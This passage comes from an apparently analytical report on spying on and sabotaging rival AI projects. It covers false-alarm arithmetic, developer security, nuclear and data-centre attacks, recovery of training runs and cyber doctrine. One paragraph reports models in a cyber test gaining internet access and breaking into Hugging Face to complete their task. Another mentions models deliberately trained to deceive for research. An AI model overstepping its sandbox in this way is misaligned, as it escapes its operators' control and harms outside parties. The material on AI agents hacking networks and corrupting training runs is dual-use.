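- **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, many of them at several sites, and each is a separate target for collection.
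- **Reaction.** Spying is itself provocative, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

Fully automated AI research, the red line that MAIM's proponents favour, is particularly hard to observe. A data centre can look much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated AI researchers. Its main user may also be unclear, because AI companies rent capacity from others. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. CNAS's report on AGI says that its emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", and recommends tracking the performance of frontier systems as well as their inputs.

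A foreign government can measure the performance of publicly sold models by opening an account, but developers may use their most advanced models only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security, describes internal models as the most opaque to outsiders. Some of them would also be easy to misread. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and they deliberately train other models to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the problem. A spy who found one of these models might report a safety experiment as a reckless project.

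A developer's care is the hardest thing to judge. Its published safety policy describes what it has promised to do. To find out whether it keeps that promise, a spy would need a source inside the company or access to its messages to learn what the tests found, who had the authority to stop a training run, and whether anyone had used that authority.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems, like other escalation risks, come with any race to superintelligence. Governments would be badly informed without MAIM too, but a policy of sabotage makes some of their mistakes more dangerous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In an ordinary race, this mistake might lead Washington to spend more or test less, but if Washington has prepared to sabotage threatening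 projects, it might attack the cloud service.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate indicator can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected projects have crossed a red line, and that an indicator catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 50 have crossed the line, and the indicator flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged project has really crossed the line is

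45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

About two thirds of the alarms are therefore false, which makes the indicator a poor basis for an attack. It is still useful for reassurance, because only 5 of the 860 projects it does not flag, or about 0.6 per cent, have crossed the line.

If a government adds a second indicator that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, and acts only when both raise an alarm, the probability that a flagged project is dangerous rises to 81 per cent. However, the government then misses 19 per cent of the dangerous projects instead of 10. Two indicators that both measure computing power would not bring this benefit, because a large cloud service would set off both. A report from a human source would be a better complement to a satellite picture. If rivals hide well enough that the single indicator catches only half of the dangerous projects, the share of its alarms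 that are correct falls to 21 per cent.

A government might attack even if the chance that its target was dangerous were only 32 per cent. It would hit 95 harmless projects for every 45 dangerous ones it stopped, so it would gain on average if it valued stopping a dangerous project at more than about 2.1 times the harm of hitting a harmless one. Leaders who thought a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjugation could easily value it that highly. The fear that makes threats of sabotage believable therefore also makes leaders willing to act on weak evidence.

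### How well developers protect their secrets

How much a spy can learn from inside depends on the developer's security. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) proposed five security levels. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level 4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and at level 5 it can plausibly claim to stop most of their top-priority operations.

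*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026, which is not enough against a determined state. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart puts most of them slightly lower, between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including against theft and sabotage of its models.

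Anthropic had several security lapses in 2026. In March, it exposed information about its unreleased Mythos model through a misconfigured website system and mistakenly published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. Anthropic considers the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group kept using it regularly, though not for hacking, according to a source cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

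The most informative case became public on 26 October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, had tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

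The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's software before it turned to the outside suppliers. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. An unnamed Trump administration official was less reassured, saying that if a new start-up could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

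If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders failed to reach the assets most dangerous in the wrong hands but did reach some of the best evidence of the company's intentions and how careful it is. A spy would learn from meeting transcripts and staff messages whether managers were ignoring safety warnings. At a company like this, a foreign state might be able to judge how responsible a project is even if it couldn't steal the model. One incident cannot establish that, and Cathedral's test provides little evidence of how a state with years to prepare and insiders at the company would fare.

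Arnold expects spying to favour China. Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate than American ones because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own citizens. Many of them release their models openly, so anyone can download and test those models without spying. Washington would find it hardest to learn about the models and plans they keep private.

### Whether spying calms rivals or alarms them

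Governments that know little about a rival tend to plan for the worst. In 1961, American satellite photographs helped to show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. Spying on a rival's AI projects could ease fears in the same way if it showed that the rival was behind or was using its chips for ordinary products. But if it revealed that the rival had a secret lead, the spying government would have a reason to speed up its own work.

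Spying also changes what the target does. A company that discovers an intrusion may publish less, restrict what its staff can discuss and hide sensitive work, leaving every outsider worse informed. It also can't easily tell what the intruder wanted. Harris and Harris want intelligence on adversaries to inform the development of American offensive tools, and a target that expected this would reasonably treat any spy as a possible saboteur. The same break-in can also yield secrets that speed up the spy's own project. Arnold sees only "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its methods to beat it.

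These objections apply much more strongly to intrusion than to watching from outside. A satellite picture damages nothing and contains few secrets worth copying, and states have long known that others photograph their territory. An intrusion is riskier, but it can provide evidence that satellites can't of what a project intends and how careful it is. The case for intrusion is strongest when outside evidence has raised a serious suspicion that only inside information could settle.

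### Stealing the model itself

A government that has a copy of the weights can run the model and test it directly, which gives better evidence of capability than any estimate based on buildings or chips. The government also acquires the capability, which narrows the gap with its rival.

Theft could reduce the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it thought it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. A developer that expected theft would also expect to gain less from winning, so it would have less reason to race. But theft also shortens a careful leader's head start, leaving it less time to spend on safety.

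The new owner can also retrain the model to remove safeguards, or run it with less supervision than the original developer did. It may guard the file badly, and a criminal group could then steal it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that malicious actors who obtained the most capable models could use them to speed up cyberattacks or create new pandemics.

Theft also makes loss of control more likely. If each holder of a model independently had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of two holders did so would be 19 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the danger came from a flaw in the model that no owner could manage, and larger if the thief were more careless than the original owner. Stealing a model can make sense to preserve the balance of power, but a government that mainly feared loss of control would have little reason to do it.

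### Spying compared with agreed verification

States could get much of the same knowledge by agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a combination of methods, including inspections, cameras in data centres and information from equipment suppliers. Inspectors can look at the chips, and data centres can keep records of how the chips were used. A government can also quote an inspector's findings in public, whereas it may have to keep a spy's report secret to protect the source.

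Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a modest bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but both could keep developing AI. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare them with chip inventories and request access if the two did not match. The bargain would lead to fewer surprises, but Daley concedes that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join. Spying has the advantage here because it does not need the rival's consent.

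Inspections can also leak secrets. Daley cites the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because each inspection provided both assurance and a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. For AI, hardware that uses cryptography to confirm how chips were used could reveal less about the training process, though Daley expects that limiting what inspectors see will leave some uncertainty.

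In practice the two approaches overlap. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers and cyber operations as verification methods, alongside interviews by international inspectors. Inspectors are best at checking the sites a country has declared, so somebody still has to look for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls.

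Records of chip use would not show whether a developer was being careful either. They could confirm that a training run took place, but not whether anyone had tested the model before using it for AI research. An agreement would have to give inspectors access to test results and safety staff, which companies would probably resist more than a count of their chips.

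## How much delay sabotage can buy

How long an attack would delay a dangerous AI project depends on both the damage and how quickly engineers can repair machines, move work elsewhere and start again. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a large training run, so the evidence has to come from attacks on nuclear programmes since 1981 and on commercial data centres in 2026.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

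Stuxnet is malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Its apparent target was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, with further processing, for bombs. CBS News, citing the security company Symantec, reported that Stuxnet made centrifuges spin until they broke while operators saw normal readings.

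*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concludes from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010. That was between 11 and 12 per cent of the 8,692 installed by November 2009. The damage was concentrated in one section, where operators disconnected 1,804 of 2,952 machines. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, so Stuxnet may have broken roughly as many in a few months as could normally fail in a year.

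Recovery was slow in the worst-hit section, a third of which was still idle in August 2010. The plant's output of enriched uranium still rose during the months of heaviest breakage and then held steady, though far below what the machines were designed to produce. Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was limited damage that was hard to detect. They could not rule out that badly made parts had caused the breakage.

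Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran differ widely. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical. The sceptics can point to Iran's rising output of enriched uranium. Arguing for a long delay means comparing that output with what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe.

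Later sabotage at Natanz followed a similar course. In July 2020 an explosion destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Israeli officials and nuclear experts expected it to delay Iran's advanced centrifuges by one to two years. Just over eight months later, The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had started up a group of 174 advanced machines. This suggested a quicker recovery, although Iran could have started them without rebuilding the assembly plant. A blackout then hit Natanz in April 2021.

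By late May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three sites, according to Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programmes. That was about twice the number installed before Stuxnet did its damage. The largest cut in between came from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges. Iran began to rebuild after the United States left the deal in 2018.

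### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. The raid did what its planners intended, since Iraq never obtained plutonium from the reactor. But in a 2011 study, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid also triggered a secret weapons programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites, which was a harder and slower route to a bomb. According to figures cited by Dan Reiter, another political scientist, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. A decade after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

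Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway and that Israel closed off his easiest way to get one. Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak secretly. If the critics are right, estimates of delay based only on physical damage are too high, because they leave out the extra money and people that a government commits after an attack. After sabotage, an AI company training a commercial model might likewise become part of a secret state project, which spies would find harder to follow.

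### The 2025 strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Fordow, which lies deep underground. Within weeks, analysts and officials had published very different estimates of the result:

- The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues also work, judged that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment programme.
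- CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was more cautious. It called any assessment of the underground damage speculative and thought Iran might soon restore a few groups of centrifuges, though not its prewar capacity.
- A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months.
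- The Pentagon put it at one to two years.

Some of these estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran would need years to replace 18,000 centrifuges, but it might need only months to get a few hundred running. The second estimate matters because Iran's stock of enriched uranium probably survived, including material enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapon grade. Iran Watch noted that small, undeclared sites would make the most sense for a future rush to build a bomb. But the strikes also damaged the laboratories and killed some of the people Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon.

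By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again, so nobody will learn how long Iran would have taken to recover if left alone. The renewed war also suggests that a government relying on attacks to hold back a determined state may have to repeat them.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

Early in that war, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon told customers that the strikes had caused structural damage and cut the power, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some cases (Fortune, 2026).

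Cloud companies divide a region into several zones so that an accident in one does not disable the others. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the drones defeated this standard arrangement by damaging more than one zone at once. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September, about six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

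Russian strikes on Kyiv that month had much shorter effects. Strikes on 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households, but one provider restored service to most of its customers within two hours (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two more attacks. The company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on 25 September. The next day, its competitor Cosmonova had to shut down a data centre, which took several television channels off the air.

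Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 11 October against Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. Drones hit three of the company's six main data centres and shut down two. Russians could not call taxis, make some payments or read their email. Yandex had regularly practised losing one centre and moving its work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode and the company had no spare capacity left.

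Some Yandex services began to return within days, but full recovery took much longer. A month later, the company had restored access to about 97 per cent of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. An industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

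In both the Gulf and Russia, the attackers did the most lasting harm by hitting several sites that the owner had expected to back one another up. A saboteur who can reach only one site should expect a result closer to Datagroup's.

### How far a training project resembles a cloud service

News reports about a strike's effects on taxis and payments exaggerate what the same strike would do to an AI project. A cloud service fails its customers as soon as it stops, but a training run has no customers waiting for it, and its developers can pause it for a week and lose only a week of progress.

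An AI project can also protect its data more easily than a cloud company can. A cloud company stores files for thousands of customers, who change them constantly and may forget to make backups. An AI developer mainly needs copies of its training data, its software and the latest state of the model, and it can keep these in several places.

Lost hardware would be harder for an AI project to replace than it was for Amazon's customers. They could move to other regions because each needed only a little capacity, but few buildings in the world could take over a frontier training run. The Yandex strikes give some indication of the problem. Drones hit the data centres that housed the company's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace under export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*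 expects the strikes to set back Russian AI for that reason. This inference is based on where the machines were, and a strike can close a building without destroying every chip inside.

All these attacks also took place in wartime, when Iran, Russia and Ukraine could strike openly and return the next night. A peacetime saboteur would be less free to repeat an attack.

### What an AI project can recover

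During a training run, developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. If an attack stops the computation, they can restart from the last checkpoint once the hardware works again. If they save a checkpoint every six hours, a sudden shutdown destroys at most six hours of computation, and the rest of the delay is repair time.

Quiet corruption can cause a longer delay. Suppose saboteurs start corrupting a 100-day training run on day 40, and the engineers notice on day 60 and need five days to find the cause. They return to the checkpoint from day 40 and finish on day 125, which is 25 days late. Each additional day that the corruption goes unnoticed adds another day of delay. Abecassis of MIRI expects engineers to notice fairly early, because they track a model's performance closely throughout training.

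After the training run, the finished weights are like Iran's uranium stock, since copies can survive the loss of the machines. Even a developer that lost every copy could build on a model that another company had published, or on a stolen one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that models with published weights lagged the best ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber skills, and it found smaller gaps in later tests. If the gap is similar for other skills, losing its own models would set a leading developer back by less than a year.

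Published weights do not help a developer that has lost the chips to train the next model. Spare computing power is scarce, and a developer replacing a large cluster would have to compete for it with other AI companies. Power equipment could be an even worse bottleneck for an American project sabotaged by China, because it might have to order new generators and transformers from Chinese factories.

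### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a training run would take *T* days and that saboteurs destroy a share *f* of its chips at the start. If the remaining chips work at their usual speed, the run takes

*T* / (1 − *f*)

days. A loss of 11 per cent, the share of centrifuges that Abecassis gives for Stuxnet, stretches a 100-day run to 100 / 0.89, or about 112 days. If the same loss comes halfway through, only the second half slows down, and the delay is about six days instead of twelve.

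The developer will also try to replace what it lost. If replacements arrive after *R* days and the run is still going, the delay is *f* × *R*, because the project lacked a fraction *f* of its chips for *R* days. The table applies both formulas to a 100-day run. It uses the six-month replacement time from the Yandex report, although AI chips could take more or less time to replace than Russian server equipment.

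| Share of chips lost at the start | Delay with no replacement | Delay if replacements arrive after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 12 days | 12 days |
| 25% | 33 days | 33 days |
| 50% | 100 days | 90 days |
| 75% | 300 days | 135 days |
| 100% | The run never finishes | 180 days |

Small attacks therefore cause very little delay. To gain six months, the saboteur has to destroy the entire cluster and prevent the developer from renting another. If the developer can rent a full replacement within 30 days, even destroying the whole cluster delays the run by at most 30 days. The figures may also overstate the harm to the project as a whole, since researchers can use the waiting time to improve their methods, making the postponed run more efficient.

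Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months from 2022 to 2025. The gap between models with published and unpublished weights was also no more than several months, which is a rough check on their figure because many Chinese developers publish their weights. A twelve-day delay is about a fifteenth of a six-month lead, and a 90-day delay is half of it. Two successful attacks causing 90-day delays would be enough to change who is ahead.

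The size of the lead also limits how much time sabotage can gain for safety, because attacking the leader cannot delay the first superintelligence past the date when the runner-up builds one. Suppose an American project would produce superintelligence in 24 months and a Chinese one in 30. If China delays the American project by nine months, to month 33, the Chinese project will finish first and the world will have gained six months. If the United States attacks the Chinese project instead, the first superintelligence will still arrive in month 24, unless the Americans choose to slow down.

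Sabotage can delay superintelligence for longer if both sides suffer it. Abecassis reports that in *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers assume about how well sabotage works.

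A steady slowdown of this kind could still be useful. If sabotage deprived both projects of a fifth of their computing time, and progress slowed in proportion, two years of work would take two and a half. But the saboteurs would have to keep it up for the whole period, while the defenders learned from each attack. Abecassis also points out that an AI project's chips can differ in make and belong to several operators, so an attack designed to destroy one kind may not work on the rest. Staff who noticed the damage spreading could switch off the power.

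### What the December 2026 cyber test adds

AI is quickly making it easier to break into networks, which makes repeated sabotage more practical. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulation that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Earlier simulations contained a weakness for the model to find, but the builders deliberately left no way into this one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five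 hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its simulations before. Human specialists who can do this are scarce, which has limited how many targets a state can attack at once. At $168 a run, computing costs would hardly limit a government.

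Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two ways in which the test was easier than a real operation. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An AI company under attack could cut off an intruder, change passwords or take systems offline, and one mistake that alerts the defenders can end an operation that took months to prepare. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. These would limit an ordinary customer, but would hinder a government less if it had stolen the weights or persuaded the developer to cooperate.

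Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in any system they control first. But an intruder needs only one weakness that the defenders missed, so it is hard to predict which side will gain more. The test also ended once the model had compromised the network, so it did not measure how much damage an intruder could then do to a training run, or how quickly engineers with clean checkpoints could undo it.

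## Standing operations inside foreign networks

A state that wants to be able to sabotage a training run at short notice has to start work long before it decides to act. Most preparation for a serious cyberattack takes place inside the target's network, and the resulting tools seldom work anywhere else, whereas a state can build missiles at home and choose their targets later.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might affect a crisis between the United States and China, gives Stuxnet as an example of an attack that needed long preparation. The attackers spied on Iranian targets for months, perhaps years, to learn how to manipulate the centrifuges there, and their code would have been useless against North Korean ones. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 relied more on long reconnaissance than on clever tools. Attacks that need no such preparation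 tend to be weak, like the Iranian operations against American banks in 2012.

The American military calls this work operational preparation of the environment. It includes mapping a network, finding its weaknesses and keeping a way back in, often through software flaws that the intruder keeps secret. According to the study, preparation that starts after a crisis has begun almost certainly comes too late.

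With AI, breaking into a network may no longer be the slow part of an operation. In the AI Security Institute's December 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically compromised a well-built network in less than a day. A saboteur would still need time to learn how to corrupt a training run without its engineers noticing, but a state content to shut down a data centre crudely might be able to wait until a crisis to break in.

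### Defend forward and persistent engagement

The United States already has a doctrine for operating inside foreign networks in peacetime. Since 2018 it has aimed to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, set out the theory behind standing operations. Computer networks connect every state to its rivals, so their hackers are in constant contact. No defence or method of attack works for long, and many small intrusions can add up to a serious loss of national power. A state that waits for a major attack before responding will therefore fall behind, so it should operate continuously, as close as possible to where its adversaries work. US Cyber Command, which runs these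 operations for the US military, predicted that this would force many adversaries to spend more on defence and attack less.

Unlike deterrence, persistent engagement does not depend on changing the adversary's mind. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect limits to emerge through tacit bargaining, as each side learns what the other will tolerate by watching how it reacts. They conclude that fears of uncontrollable escalation are unwarranted. Later that year, in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller (2018) acknowledged that states might still disagree about which operations were acceptable.

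The doctrine does not fit AI projects well. A training run is not an attack on anyone's network, so a government would have to treat building a dangerous model as a hostile act in itself. Tacit limits also depend on repetition. Rival states have had about three decades to get used to one another's hacking, but sabotage of a large training run has no known precedent to show what the victim would tolerate.

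### What American law and policy allow

A section of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, allows the Secretary of Defense, with the appropriate authorisation, to conduct secret cyber operations outside armed conflict to defend the United States and its allies. The permitted purposes include "preparation of the environment". The law also classes these operations as traditional military activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that this exempts them from the rules for covert action, which require the president to make a formal finding and notify the intelligence committees. Instead, the Pentagon briefs Congress's defence committees every quarter.

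The military's authority to prepare may not extend to sabotaging a foreign training run in peacetime. Another provision of the same 2018 defence act allows the military to disrupt adversaries in foreign cyberspace in response to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks". A company training a dangerous model would not clearly be conducting such a campaign, so a president who wanted to stop the training might have to treat the sabotage as covert action.

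Fewer officials can now block an operation. Barack Obama's 2012 directive required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, including one meant only to collect intelligence. A general on the Joint Staff said that "anyone could stop" an operation along the way under that process. In 2018, Donald Trump replaced the directive with a classified memorandum that reportedly gives Cyber Command more authority.

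In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), the White House promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and boasts of supporting the operation to "obliterate" Iran's nuclear infrastructure. The strategy contains no plan to stop dangerous AI projects abroad. Its main commitments on AI are to secure American data centres and models and to use AI in cyber defence and disruption.

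In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), Erica Lonergan sees the Trump administration's cyber strategy as a continuation of policy since 2018, including under Joe Biden. She also sees a growing consensus that Washington should worry less about escalation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found it unclear whether the administration would ask for new powers. In August, Trump created a programme that lets companies conduct cyber operations under federal direction, but only against foreign criminal groups. According to Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026), the programme excludes state-directed hackers.

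### What the known operations achieved

In November 2018 Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that had run an influence campaign before the 2016 US election. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that this was part of the first offensive cyber campaign against Russia to protect an American election. The brief outage covered the midterm elections and the period immediately afterwards, according to The Washington Times (2019). It may have kept the agency quiet while Americans voted, but there is no public evidence of lasting damage.

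Two years later Cyber Command attacked Trickbot, a network of at least a million computers that Russian-speaking criminals had hijacked, often to spread ransomware. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that someone with inside access had twice ordered infected computers to disconnect from the criminals' servers, and had put millions of false records in their database. Officials quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020) hoped to distract the operators for a while but did not expect to dismantle the network permanently. Microsoft and a financial industry group then disconnected servers at 19 internet addresses under a court order. According to Proofpoint (2020), the combined effect was moderate and short-lived.

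These results are more useful against an election operation than against an AI project. An election has a fixed date, so a short interruption can achieve the whole aim, but a developer can usually resume a training run afterward.

The wider record is also disappointing. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) finds no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of persistent engagement. Cyber Command had predicted fewer attacks, so this is a fair test, though attacks might have increased even more without the policy. Healey and Snyder add that one of the steepest known falls in hostile activity followed political pressure. The Obama administration began pressing China in 2013 to stop stealing companies' secrets, and China later cut such operations sharply.

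### How the same conduct looks to its target

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, has kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. American agencies said in 2024 that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, and treated the access itself as a serious threat.

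The United States appears to do much the same. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American preparations against the Russian power grid had become more aggressive. American law can treat such intrusions as "preparation of the environment", but a Russian engineer who found one would have as much reason for alarm as an American who found Volt Typhoon.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that shows one use for such access. On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. Their opponent was an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side.

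The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. A delay of that length matters a great deal to an army that must cross an ocean quickly. The agent later attacked logistics software and the data planners use to schedule cargo. An AI developer would have more to fear from this move towards corrupting data than from a short disruption. CSIS did not measure whether the attacks made war more likely, and recommended including that risk in future games.

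### The cybersecurity dilemma

A defender who discovers an intruder often cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing an attack, because both require access to the same systems. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that this uncertainty can set two states against each other even when neither wants to harm the other. If they do not trust each other, each will find it prudent to break into the other's networks and will feel threatened by the other's intrusion.

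Even defence can require an intrusion. In one example Buchanan gives, the National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools, their past victims and their next targets. A Chinese official who found the Americans there could not have reliably known that their purpose was defensive. A promise to use the access only for spying would not help much, since the intruder could change its mind. A 2013 Chinese military text quoted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that a keystroke can turn surveillance into attack, though it also describes surveillance as unlikely to trigger a crisis.

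Defenders can also be wrong about who is responsible. In 1998 intruders entered American military networks during a period of tension with Iraq, and a senior general feared that they could disrupt a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cyber test had gained access to the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to complete their task. A government that finds an intruder may now have to consider the possibility that an AI model broke in without anyone ordering it to.

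### Whether cyber operations escalate

Researchers have found little evidence that cyber operations lead to escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011, and that the incidents were mostly limited in scale. Jacquelyn Schneider found that in five of six wargames played at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. The players held back partly because they feared escalation, so this is weaker evidence that cyberattacks are safe than it seems. In surveys, Americans were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

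*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* offers two explanations for this restraint. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify a war, and a government may even see a cyberattack as a sign that its adversary wants to avoid open fighting. The study also cautions that these findings might not hold in a serious crisis. When it appeared in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Surveys and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute because participants don't have to fear losing a real war. The study concludes that the risk of unintended escalation "cannot be dismissed".

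The same evidence can justify different decisions depending on what is at stake. Suppose leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder is preparing sabotage, and that using force would prevent it but do 50 units of harm. Force is then justified only if the sabotage would do more than 50 / 0.2 = 250 units of harm. The government should tolerate the risk to a bank's website if sabotaging it would do 20 units of harm. But if leaders think national survival depends on the targeted project, they might put the harm at 5,000, and any chance above 1 per cent would justify force. Removing the intruder would usually do less harm than using force, but it takes time, and leaders in a crisis may not think they have any.

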